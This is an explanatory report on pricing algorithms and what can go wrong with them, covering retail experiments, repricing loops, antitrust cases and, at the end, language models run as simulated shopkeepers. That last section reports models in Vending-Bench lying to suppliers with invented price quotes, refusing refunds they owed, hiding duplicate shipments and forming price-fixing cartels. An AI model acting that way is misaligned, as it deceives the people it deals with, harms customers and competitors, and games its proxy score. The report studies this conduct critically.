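Rewarding revenue per visitor worked well for luxury goods, where revenue per visitor rose when prices fell, with a correlation of −0.57 over 90 days. For everyday goods, the correlation was 0.15, and revenue per visitor was too unstable for the software to learn from reliably. For these products, Liu and colleagues instead rewarded the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day.

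If the earlier day is always the day before, this reward gives the software a different signal to learn from but does not change the goal. Let R_t be revenue per visitor on day t, and let γ be the value of each day's reward relative to the previous day's. Summing over all days from t = 1 onwards, the total reward is

Σ γ^(t−1) (R_t − R_(t−1)) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) R_t − R_0.

The software cannot affect R_0, the level before it starts, so the pricing policy with the highest total reward also has the highest discounted revenue per visitor.

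Revenue per visitor is still a proxy, and it can rise while total revenue falls if the price affects how many people visit. In an invented example, a product priced at 100 yuan attracts 1,000 visitors and sells 50 units, which is 5 yuan per visitor. At 120 yuan, half as many people click on it, so it has 500 visitors and sells 30 units. Revenue per visitor rises by 44 per cent to 7.2 yuan, but total revenue falls by 28 per cent. Liu and colleagues do not report that this happened on Tmall.

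Liu and colleagues had no accurate simulator of shoppers, and mistakes on the live site could quickly become expensive. They first trained the software on prices that specialists had set and the sales that followed, and kept its own prices within each product's historical range.

They also used past records to check the software before it set any real prices. For each rule, they averaged the reward from the times when the specialists had set a price close to the one the rule would have chosen. Unlike Smith and colleagues, they did not weight these matches by their probability. In the busy-day shop, this calculation would repeat the original mistake of favouring $12. Dividing the reward by the number of visitors would remove some of this bias, but not the part that arises if visitors on busy days are also keener to buy.

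A live trial could avoid the problem, but Liu and colleagues say it was illegal to show different customers different prices at the same time. So they compared products priced by the software with similar ones priced by managers, matching them by brand, category and past sales. In a clearance sale, the software priced 500 luxury items and managers priced 2,000. Before the sale, revenue per visitor was the same for both groups. During it, revenue per visitor was 0.22 on the study's scale for the software's items and 0.16 for the managers' items.

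The managers cut prices below cost and made a loss on average, while the software made a profit. The managers' revenue per visitor still quadrupled, so their sale would have looked like a success judged by revenue alone. The comparison may favour the software, however, because it was rewarded for profit per visitor, and the managers may have cared more about clearing stock.

In a second trial, the software priced 1,000 everyday products for 30 days and managers priced 3,000 similar ones. Revenue per visitor rose from a year earlier in both groups, but the increase was about five times as large for the products the software priced. If revenue per visitor had risen by 1 per cent for the managers' products, it would have risen by about 5 per cent for the software's.

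Liu and colleagues then split the software's products at random between two algorithms, and the one that could choose any price within a range did better than the one limited to 100 price bands. This was the only random comparison in the trials, so the comparison with managers depends on how well the products matched. A close match also has a drawback, since similar products compete with each other. If the software cut the price of one handbag, some of the extra buyers might otherwise have bought a similar handbag in the managers' group.

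### Zalando's tests by article

Zalando's newer tests, in 2023 and 2024, did use random assignment. Birr and colleagues randomised articles instead of customers, so that everyone in a country would see the same price for a given shoe. They also assigned similar articles in clusters to limit competition between the two groups. The tests covered 6.2 million articles, and the 95 per cent interval for the 6 per cent gain in profit runs from 0.8 to 11 per cent.

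Profit rose by 16.7 per cent in Germany, much more than average. Birr and colleagues suggest that the system may work best in large markets with plenty of data. But the best result among many tests is likely to be partly luck, for the same reason that the highest of ten price estimates is usually too high, so the pooled figure of 6 per cent is a safer guide.

Each test lasted 4 to 10 days. The system's objective includes profit over the next season, but a test this short cannot show whether discounts reduced purchases in the following weeks.

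### When a test ends too soon

A short price test can measure one week's sales correctly and still lead a pricing system to learn a false rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop buys detergent for $2 a box and normally sells 100 boxes a week at $4. It cuts the price to $3 for one week in half of its branches, chosen at random. Households stock up, so those branches sell less over the next two weeks.

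| Week | Boxes sold without a sale | Profit | Boxes sold with a sale in week 1 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $200 | 220 at $3 | $220 |
| 2 | 100 | $200 | 50 at $4 | $100 |
| 3 | 100 | $200 | 80 at $4 | $160 |
| Total | 300 | $600 | 350 | $480 |

The sale appears to have increased profit by 10 per cent after one week, but after three weeks it has reduced profit by 20 per cent. The sale earns an extra $20 at first, but the shop loses $2 in profit on each box that a household would otherwise have bought later at the regular price. The sale raises profit only if it displaces fewer than 10 later purchases, and here it displaces 70.

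The shop's later records would make the false rule look even better. Suppose the shop's software adopts the rule and holds a sale every third week, and households respond the same way each time. A sale week earns $220, while the other two weeks earn $100 and $160, an average of $130. Average profit has fallen from $200 to $160 a week, but the sale appears to earn 69 per cent more than the regular price because the harm from each sale is recorded as lower profit at $4.

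A shop that tosses a coin every week to choose the price has a similar problem. Many of its regular-price weeks will come soon after a sale, so the comparison will still favour the sale. The shop needs to leave enough time between price changes for households to use up their stocks, or assign each branch one pricing pattern for several months.

In *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (2006), Igal Hendel and Aviv Nevo used two years of household purchases of laundry detergent to measure the effect of stockpiling. They found that models which ignored stockpiling overestimated by 30 per cent how strongly a brand's sales respond to a lasting change in its own price. Their data came from ordinary shopping, but randomising the prices would not have corrected the error, because households also stock up during sales that are chosen at random.

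### When products compete with each other

A test can also mislead when a change in one product's price affects sales of another. Suppose a shop sells two similar coffees at $6. If one costs p dollars and the other r, weekly sales of the first are

480 − 90p + 60r.

At $6 each, the shop sells 300 packs of each coffee and takes $1,800 from each. If it raised both prices to $6.60, it would sell 282 packs of each and take $1,861 from each, an increase of 3 per cent. Suppose instead that it tests the higher price on one coffee, chosen at random. Some customers switch to the cheaper coffee, so the shop sells 246 packs at $6.60 and 336 at $6. Revenue is $1,624 from the more expensive coffee and $2,016 from the cheaper one. The higher price appears to reduce revenue by 19 per cent, even though charging it for both coffees would increase revenue.

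The random assignment is sound, but the test compares a more expensive coffee with a cheaper one that some of its customers have switched to. Each extra dollar appears to reduce sales by 150, but raising both prices by a dollar would reduce sales of each coffee by only 30. The shop could notice the problem by adding up the revenue from both coffees, which rose from $3,600 to $3,640 during the test.

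*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) proves that a standard test can favour the less profitable price in this way. In its model, the error always favours lower prices. A test may make a profitable price increase look unprofitable, but it will not make an unprofitable increase look profitable. A result that favours a price cut is therefore less reliable than one that favours an increase. The paper also derives a correction for tests that split the products equally between the two prices.

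They then applied the model to published estimates of demand for Airbnb rentals in large American cities. In every city, a test that randomised prices by listing could give the wrong sign. This makes the error plausible in practice, but it doesn't show that Airbnb ever changed its prices because of it. Two experiments on Airbnb give more direct evidence of competition between listings. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) estimates that this competition accounted for at least 32.6 per cent of one measured effect.

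A company can reduce the error by grouping competing products and giving every product in a group the same treatment, as Zalando did. It can also randomise by customer, so that each shopper sees either all the old prices or all the new ones. But shoppers can affect each other too. If customers who see the low price buy the last rooms in a hotel, none are left for those who see the high price, and the high price looks worse than it is. Customers may also compare prices and object to the test.

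### The price tests on Instacart

In September 2025, volunteers for three American organisations used Instacart, a grocery delivery and pickup service, to fill online baskets with the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports the results of 193 usable submissions from 437 participants. About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price, and the gap between the lowest and highest price for those items averaged 13 per cent. One Safeway in Washington, D.C. showed shoppers five prices for the same eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

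Total basket prices varied by about 7 per cent. Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, but that would happen only if the family kept getting the higher prices all year. Instacart described the tests as short-term, so the same shopper may have paid more in one test and less in another.

The higher prices did not seem to depend on who the shopper was. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and, for the Target shops, previous use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price groups at random and that ten retailers were running such tests. It had bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and advertised that Eversight's software could increase a shop's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. The company said on its website that shoppers did not know they were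 in an experiment.

The economist Albrecht (2025) argues in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* that the study found ordinary experiments, not personalised pricing. Albrecht also points out that shoppers can benefit when prices vary around the same average, because they can buy more when a price is low and less when it is high. This is true of someone who sees both prices over time, but it is less reassuring for a shopper who needs eggs today and gets the highest price, or for any shopper if the retailer uses the results to raise its average price.

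Random assignment would have protected these tests from confounding, but not from stockpiling. The items with different prices included crackers, pasta and peanut butter, which households can keep for months, so a short test could have exaggerated how much shoppers respond to a lasting price cut. The volunteers did not complete their purchases, so the study cannot show what the retailers learned about demand.

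On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It said that the tests had left some people questioning the prices they saw, and that this was not acceptable for a company built on trust. Two customers who order the same item from the same branch at the same time should now see the same price. Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches, and Instacart still offers promotions.

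The tests could not have measured how customers would react to learning about them. A shopper who reads about the experiments may stop using Instacart even if they always saw the standard price. Such losses would reduce sales in every price group, so comparing the groups would not reveal them.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from Instacart about Eversight, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool*. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC that month concerned a separate matter, its advertising of free delivery.

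On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each has 45 days from receiving its order to reply. The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

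## Deployed systems: what the public record shows

Companies rarely publish their code, so outsiders can seldom inspect a real shop's pricing software as researchers can in a simulated market. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a key reason why there was so little evidence on pricing software and competition. Usually, only an odd or unusually high price becomes public, and it could come from a learned rule, a hand-written one or a manager's decision.

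To prove that a deployed system had learned a spurious rule, an investigator would need to examine the fitted model and the data or market it learned from, then show that the rule failed once the quirk that produced it was gone. No well-documented retail case meets this standard. Alibaba's researchers had this access in the Tmall trials but did not report such a failure. The best-known cases involve hand-written rules, deliberate decisions by managers, or software that nobody outside the company has examined.

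### The $23 million book

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen heard about the listings from a researcher in his lab who had tried to buy the book. Eisen wrote in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and the two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

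Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's. Profnath charged 99.83 per cent of bordeebook's price, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, a figure that Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes from Eisen. Profnath's rule suits a seller who wants to be the cheapest by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule is stranger, but Eisen guessed that the seller did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase.

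Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays still. But if bordeebook charges B, profnath responds with 0.9983B, and bordeebook's next price is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.268B.

Each round therefore raises the prices by about 27 per cent. The formula puts bordeebook's price at about $2.2 million when Eisen's lab found the listing. Ten more rounds bring it to $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. From a starting price of $40, the same rules would reach that peak in about 56 rounds.

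With any two multipliers a and b, a starting price B becomes B(ab)ⁿ after n rounds, which grows without limit if ab is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if ab is below 1. Either seller could have checked its own multiplier and found nothing wrong.

Eisen inferred the rules without seeing any code. The inference is still strong, because only a fixed formula is likely to reproduce the same ratio to several decimal places. Software that learned from its sales would also have had feedback against raising the price, since a book priced at a million dollars presumably does not sell. The event is documented, but it almost certainly involved hand-written rules and no learning. It resembles the simulations only in that neither seller's rule allowed for the other seller's response.

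### Stock for a penny

Between 7 and 8 pm on 12 December 2014, goods from many independent sellers appeared on Amazon's British site for as little as 1p. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a Derry company's tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. The company's website called the service "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The owner of one video games retailer told the programme that the business had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of affected goods. Fortune (2014) puts the largest losses at about $30,000.

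Fortune describes the fault as a self-reinforcing loop that cut prices to a penny. For example, if two sellers each undercut the other by 5 per cent, every round multiplies the price by 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and a £40 item reaches 1p after about 80 rounds. But RepricerExpress let sellers set a minimum price, and a minimum of £30 would have stopped the fall there. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* reports that the software somehow failed to apply these minimums. A loop could explain why prices fell, but they could reach a penny only because the minimums failed too.

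Retailers who sent out their own goods could cancel the orders, and Amazon promised not to penalise them for it.

The available description suggests that the software used hand-written rules. Ben-David (2014), in *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas*, calls it "rule-based", but the post appeared on the blog of Feedvisor, another pricing-software company, which had a commercial interest in the comparison. Either way, the fault was not specification gaming, because the software broke an explicit instruction from the seller.

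### Project Nessie

Project Nessie is the closest case to the simulated seller whose rival copies its prices. The FTC describes it in its antitrust complaint against Amazon, and most of what follows is allegation.

In the early 2010s, according to the complaint, Amazon tested whether other online shops' software followed its prices. It found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". Amazon then built a tool to predict, for each product, how likely the shop with the lowest price was to follow an increase. When the chance was high enough, Amazon stopped matching the lowest price and raised its own. If the other shop followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

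The other shops often took some time to respond, which left Amazon temporarily more expensive. The FTC says that Amazon considered this worthwhile if competitors followed at least 20 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent is the point at which the expected gain in profit equals the expected loss, then

0.2 × gain when followed = 0.8 × loss when not followed,

so a successful increase must have been worth four times what a failed one cost. This is plausible, because a successful increase could last for weeks while Amazon could quickly withdraw a failed one.

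The complaint attributes more than $1 billion in extra profit to Nessie from 2016 to 2018, citing Amazon's own calculations. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by the tool, for a total of almost $194 million. In 2015, Nessie reduced Amazon's sales revenue but added $363 million to its profit, so whether it appeared to succeed that year depended on which of the two was used as the proxy.

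Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, an old pricing algorithm. He said Amazon used it to try to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low.

According to former employees, whose account GeekWire relays from the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon would match a sale price at Target, and other competitors would follow. They said that when Target ended its sale, Amazon and the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching each other.

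A simple example with invented prices shows why. Suppose two shops each charge the lowest price they can find elsewhere. Both charge $10 until a third shop holds a sale at $8, and both drop to $8. When the third shop goes back to $10, each of the two still finds $8 at the other, so neither raises its price. Any price the two share can last indefinitely, and a temporary sale elsewhere can lower it, but their rules can't raise it again. To return to $10, one of them has to raise its price first and wait for the other to copy it.

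On both accounts, Nessie probably worked by raising a price and waiting for a competitor to follow. Amazon and the FTC disagree about which prices it raised. Amazon's explanation depends on price matching having pushed those prices unsustainably low. The FTC alleges that Amazon was already selling the products at a profit and that the tool's sole purpose was to raise prices further. The former employees' account makes it believable that the project began as Amazon says, but it does not settle which prices the tool raised, because the same tool could also raise prices that matching had not pushed too low.

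Even if every allegation is true, Nessie did what Amazon wanted and did not learn a spurious rule. Amazon had tested its belief that competitors would follow, and the reported profits suggest that they often did. The rule would have failed if those competitors had changed their software, but Amazon knew it depended on their response. Managers also controlled when the tool ran. The complaint says they switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, usually pausing it for the Christmas season and Prime Day sales, when the media paid more attention to prices. Amazon paused it in 2019, and in January 2022 a senior executive asked about bringing back "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

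The competitors' software more plausibly followed a misguided rule. Matching Amazon makes sense while Amazon's prices reflect competition, but once Amazon knows that others will copy its prices, it can lead them upwards. It is unclear whether the competitors lost anything, since they could also sell at the higher price.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The law firm BCLP reports that the district court found it plausible that Amazon broke antitrust law with its ordinary price-copying algorithm, which the complaint treats separately from Nessie. Such a ruling lets a claim proceed without deciding the facts. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides responded to each other's pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. Judge John H. Chun is to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade'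 Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that this date has been in dispute because a related trial in California may be delayed.

### German petrol stations

The most detailed statistical evidence on pricing software in a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change in real time since August 2013. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two of these researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), say in a shorter article with the same title that the developers disclose little about their algorithms. According to the promotional material, the software learns from past prices, sales, costs and competitors' prices, and most customers let it run without human intervention.

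The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They used four measures:

- the number of price changes a day;
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes;
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil;
- the response to local weather.

For each measure, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them adopting in the summer of 2017, which fits the date in the promotional material. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), used three measures and counted about 30 per cent, so the estimated number of adopters depends heavily on the choice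 of measures.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead in the same way as the busy-day shop's records, because a station with a capable manager might be more likely both to buy the software and to increase its margin. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument. A brand's headquarters may help pay for the software at all its stations, and this decision should have little to do with conditions at any one of them.

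According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and ended up almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. In the 2020 draft, average prices in two-station markets rose by 4 euro cents a litre when both stations adopted. When only one did, neither prices nor margins changed on average.

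This pattern is the main reason to think that the software weakened competition. If it had increased margins by predicting demand or wholesale costs more accurately, it should also have benefited stations with no competitors and stations that were the only adopters in their markets.

The pattern does not show how competition weakened, because in the simulations both sellers that learned to punish price cuts and sellers that drifted into high prices by mistake needed a partner with similar software. Two other findings in the 2020 draft make punishment a more likely explanation. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as if the software needed time to learn. Stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price increases did not change in the same way. The simulated sellers with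 no record of each other's prices could not have responded this way.

A hand-written rule to match any price cut would produce the same immediate response, but not the year's delay. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the delay at a couple of years and notes that an earlier study found a similar timescale for collusion between people, so the delay is not unique to software. It also cites doubts about the strength of the empirical evidence. Alternatively, competing stations may have bought the same software, which could have used data from all of them to coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which product.

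Assad and colleagues give good evidence that margins rose when local competitors all changed their pricing at about the same time. They infer from prices alone that software caused the change, and they cannot tell what rule the software followed. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

### Israel's ban on prices ending in 99

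On 1 January 2014, Israel banned prices that customers could no longer pay exactly in coins. The smallest remaining coin was worth 10 agorot, or a tenth of a shekel, so a supermarket could still charge 4.90 or 5.00 shekels but not 4.99. Avner Strulov-Shlain, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, used supermarket prices and sales from 2013 to 2015 to study how retailers adapted. *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a research brief from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, summarises the results.

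Before the ban, about 45 per cent of prices ended in 99 and almost none in 00. This made sense because of left-digit bias, shoppers' tendency to pay most attention to a price's first digit. The same bias makes 4.90 a much better price for the seller than 5.00. Yet after the ban, about 40 per cent of prices moved to endings in 90 and another 20 per cent to endings in 00. Charging 5.00 instead of 4.90 reduced demand by 5 to 9 per cent.

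Suppose a product costs the shop 3 shekels and sells 100 units at 4.90, for a profit of 190 shekels. At 5.00 it sells 91 to 95 units, for a profit of 182 to 190 shekels, so the extra 10 agorot adds no profit and may reduce it by up to 4 per cent. The study estimates that, overall, mispricing cost retailers about 0.75 percentage points of profit immediately after the reform.

Retailers had apparently learned that prices ending in 99 worked without learning why, as Chicago Booth Review's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* (2026) also concludes. Shoppers might have liked the ending itself, or they might have largely ignored everything after the first digit. A price of 4.99 would work in either case, so years of sales at that price could not show which explanation was right. Once the ban took effect, a retailer who believed shoppers liked the ending had no reason to prefer 4.90 and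 might simply have rounded to the nearest permitted price, 5.00. A retailer who knew that shoppers focused on the first digit would have chosen 4.90.

As the retailers learned, the share of prices ending in 00 fell from about 20 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent within a year, and to around 3 per cent by 2018 and 2019. Some chains changed abruptly, as if head office had recognised the problem. Profit recovered within a year, and by the end of the adjustment period retailers were pricing more efficiently than before the ban. BFI attributes the original mistake to too little exploration. If retailers had tried more price endings while 99 was legal, they could have learned how shoppers respond to each.

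The event is documented, but the evidence concerns what retailers knew, not what any software had learned. The rule they used before the ban was also not spurious, because left-digit bias is real and outlasted the reform. The retailers failed when they tried to extend the rule to prices they had hardly ever charged.

### Zillow's house offers

A company that makes offers to buy has an additional problem compared with a retailer, because sellers are more likely to accept its offers when they are too high. Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme that bought houses from their owners and resold them, using software to help value them. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the programme, and it wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It said it was closing the programme because house prices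 had proved much harder to forecast than it had expected, and because expanding the business would make its earnings too volatile.

Outside commentators later put more weight on selection, meaning that owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high than offers that are too low. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and the software is equally likely to offer $280,000, $300,000 or $320,000, so its errors average zero. An owner who knows the true value always accepts the high offer, accepts the accurate one half the time and always refuses the low one. The company then pays an average of about $313,000 per house. Reducing every offer by $20,000 would remove the loss in this example, but the company would buy one house in six instead of one in two.

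This kind of selection probably affects anyone who buys houses from better-informed owners. How much it contributed to Zillow's losses is uncertain, because prices were also moving unusually fast in 2021 and the write-down does not separate the two causes. The write-down also does not show that the valuation software had learned a spurious rule, since owners would pick out the high offers even if every error were random.

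## Language models as shopkeepers and as stand-ins for shoppers

The pricing software described so far could only set prices. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to write and follow instructions, can also email a supplier, turn down a refund or offer a rival a deal. It therefore has more ways to raise its proxy objective, including some that its owner would object to. Most of the evidence comes from simulated shops, but two small tests used real money.

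### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a language model can run a small business. The model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. For one simulated year, it finds suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The model must pay a daily fee of $2 for the machine, and the run ends early if it cannot pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

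Andon Labs tells the model in its instructions that only the money in its account at the end of the year counts towards its score. The company spelled this out to make clear exactly what models should optimise. This proxy objective leaves out everything else, including customers' goodwill and any bill that would arrive later.

The public leaderboard averages five runs per model. Andon Labs ran three of the models below six times each for a separate post in September 2026. The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI and Gemini from Google.

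| Model | Average final balance | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 6 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 date from mid-November and come from a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Gemini's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Both are far below the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI.

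### Duties that the simulation does not enforce

Customers in Vending-Bench 2 can write in to demand refunds, but apparently nothing makes the model pay them. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its end-of-year review and put the saving at hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

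Under this scoring, withholding a $3 refund simply leaves $3 more in the bank. A real owner would usually want the model to refund a customer with a fair complaint, because the customer might otherwise stop buying or ask the card company to reverse the payment.

The score rises even more when the model sells stock it has not paid for. GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had never charged it for, and it kept selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If a supplier sends a second case of 24 drinks by mistake and the machine sells them at $2.15 each, the balance rises by $51.60. In a real business, the supplier would probably find the missing case in its accounts and send a bill or stop delivering. An owner who expects to trade with that supplier for years would want the model to report the mistake.

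The best-documented misconduct is inventing competing quotes. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the fake quote. On day 200 of a run, it multiplied the prices it really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as months of prices from its previous distributor, which it had dealt with for only about three weeks.

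Opus 4.6 had earlier got a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also buying from other suppliers. It placed only one more order with that supplier.

Language models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Some owners would tolerate a bluff in a negotiation because it gets them cheaper stock. Fewer would accept a fabricated price history, which a supplier could check and which could expose the business to a misrepresentation claim.

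This behavior is more like the boat that circled the lagoon for points than the hotel's bad estimate. The models raised exactly the number they were told to raise, and dishonesty helped them do so because nothing penalized it. But dishonesty was not necessary for a high score. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which led the table at the time, never lied. The best models tend to work steadily all year and find good wholesale prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers.

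### Price-fixing

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version with several sellers in which each model has its own machine at the same location. The models can email and trade with each other, but each is scored only on its own balance. They can therefore agree on prices openly, which the Q-learning sellers in the earlier simulations could not do. Such agreements between real competitors are illegal in most countries.

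The models' rate of price-fixing varied widely during 2026. In February, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its rivals, and Futurism quotes its output, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels, showed no deception of the earlier kind and made less money.

The trend then reversed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five arena games in June between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to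 other models, which gave it more opportunities to collude, though its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

Later, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, so a 2 per cent rise in sales would be enough to increase its profit. When models are scored individually, it makes sense for a model both to propose such an agreement and to break it.

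In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other and did not collude. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. But all three models lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so. The improvement on collusion therefore did not extend to honesty with suppliers. The result also depends on which models played together. Opus 4.8 never started a cartel in its June games but joined one when Fable 5 invited it, and none of the September games included a model like Fable 5.

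### Breaking a rule knowingly

Early in one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered a pricing agreement with a competitor that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In another passage, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

Unlike the language models, the hotel software that learned to raise rates to fill rooms had no way to represent that its rule might be wrong. The rule was a positive number where there should have been a negative one, and the remedy was better evidence, such as random variation in the rates. More evidence would not correct a language model that has already written that price-fixing is illegal. Its owner has to change the specification, for example by deducting unpaid refunds from the score or ending the run when a cartel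 forms, or check what the model is doing.

A model's notes make that checking easier because a person can search them for phrases such as "duplicate shipment", but they don't reliably show why the model acted. Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when encouraged to. The company suggests, in what it calls a speculative reading, that the model may avoid what is easy to detect more than what does serious harm.

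### Four models that cannot communicate

Language models can also keep prices high without any agreement, sometimes because they have misunderstood the market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in a market with the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. A cheap model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash) ran each firm. Lee told each model to maximise long-run profit but did not reveal the demand formula. In every period the model received the last 20 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself.

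Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05. Markets with four Claude firms earned on average 79 per cent of the extra profit a joint monopoly would bring, Gemini markets 72 per cent and DeepSeek markets 24 per cent. GPT markets earned slightly less than they would have under competition. Their average price was 2.62, so high that many shoppers bought nothing.

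In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini firm opened. Each firm then earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.459, or 13 times as much. A language model can thus be wrong about demand, as the hotel software was, even when it explains its pricing fluently.

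The high prices in other runs do not look like the learned punishment that Calvano and colleagues reported. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, the firm lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. A Claude firm did so 18 per cent of the time. These models had mostly stopped reacting, and prices stayed where they had settled.

This inertia determined which model earned more when Lee mixed two firms running one model with two running another. The last column gives each model's share of the extra profit from joint monopoly. A negative figure means the model earned less than it would under competition.

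| Models in the market | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | Gemini 88%, Claude 95% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | Gemini 59%, DeepSeek 87% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | Claude 27%, DeepSeek 39% |
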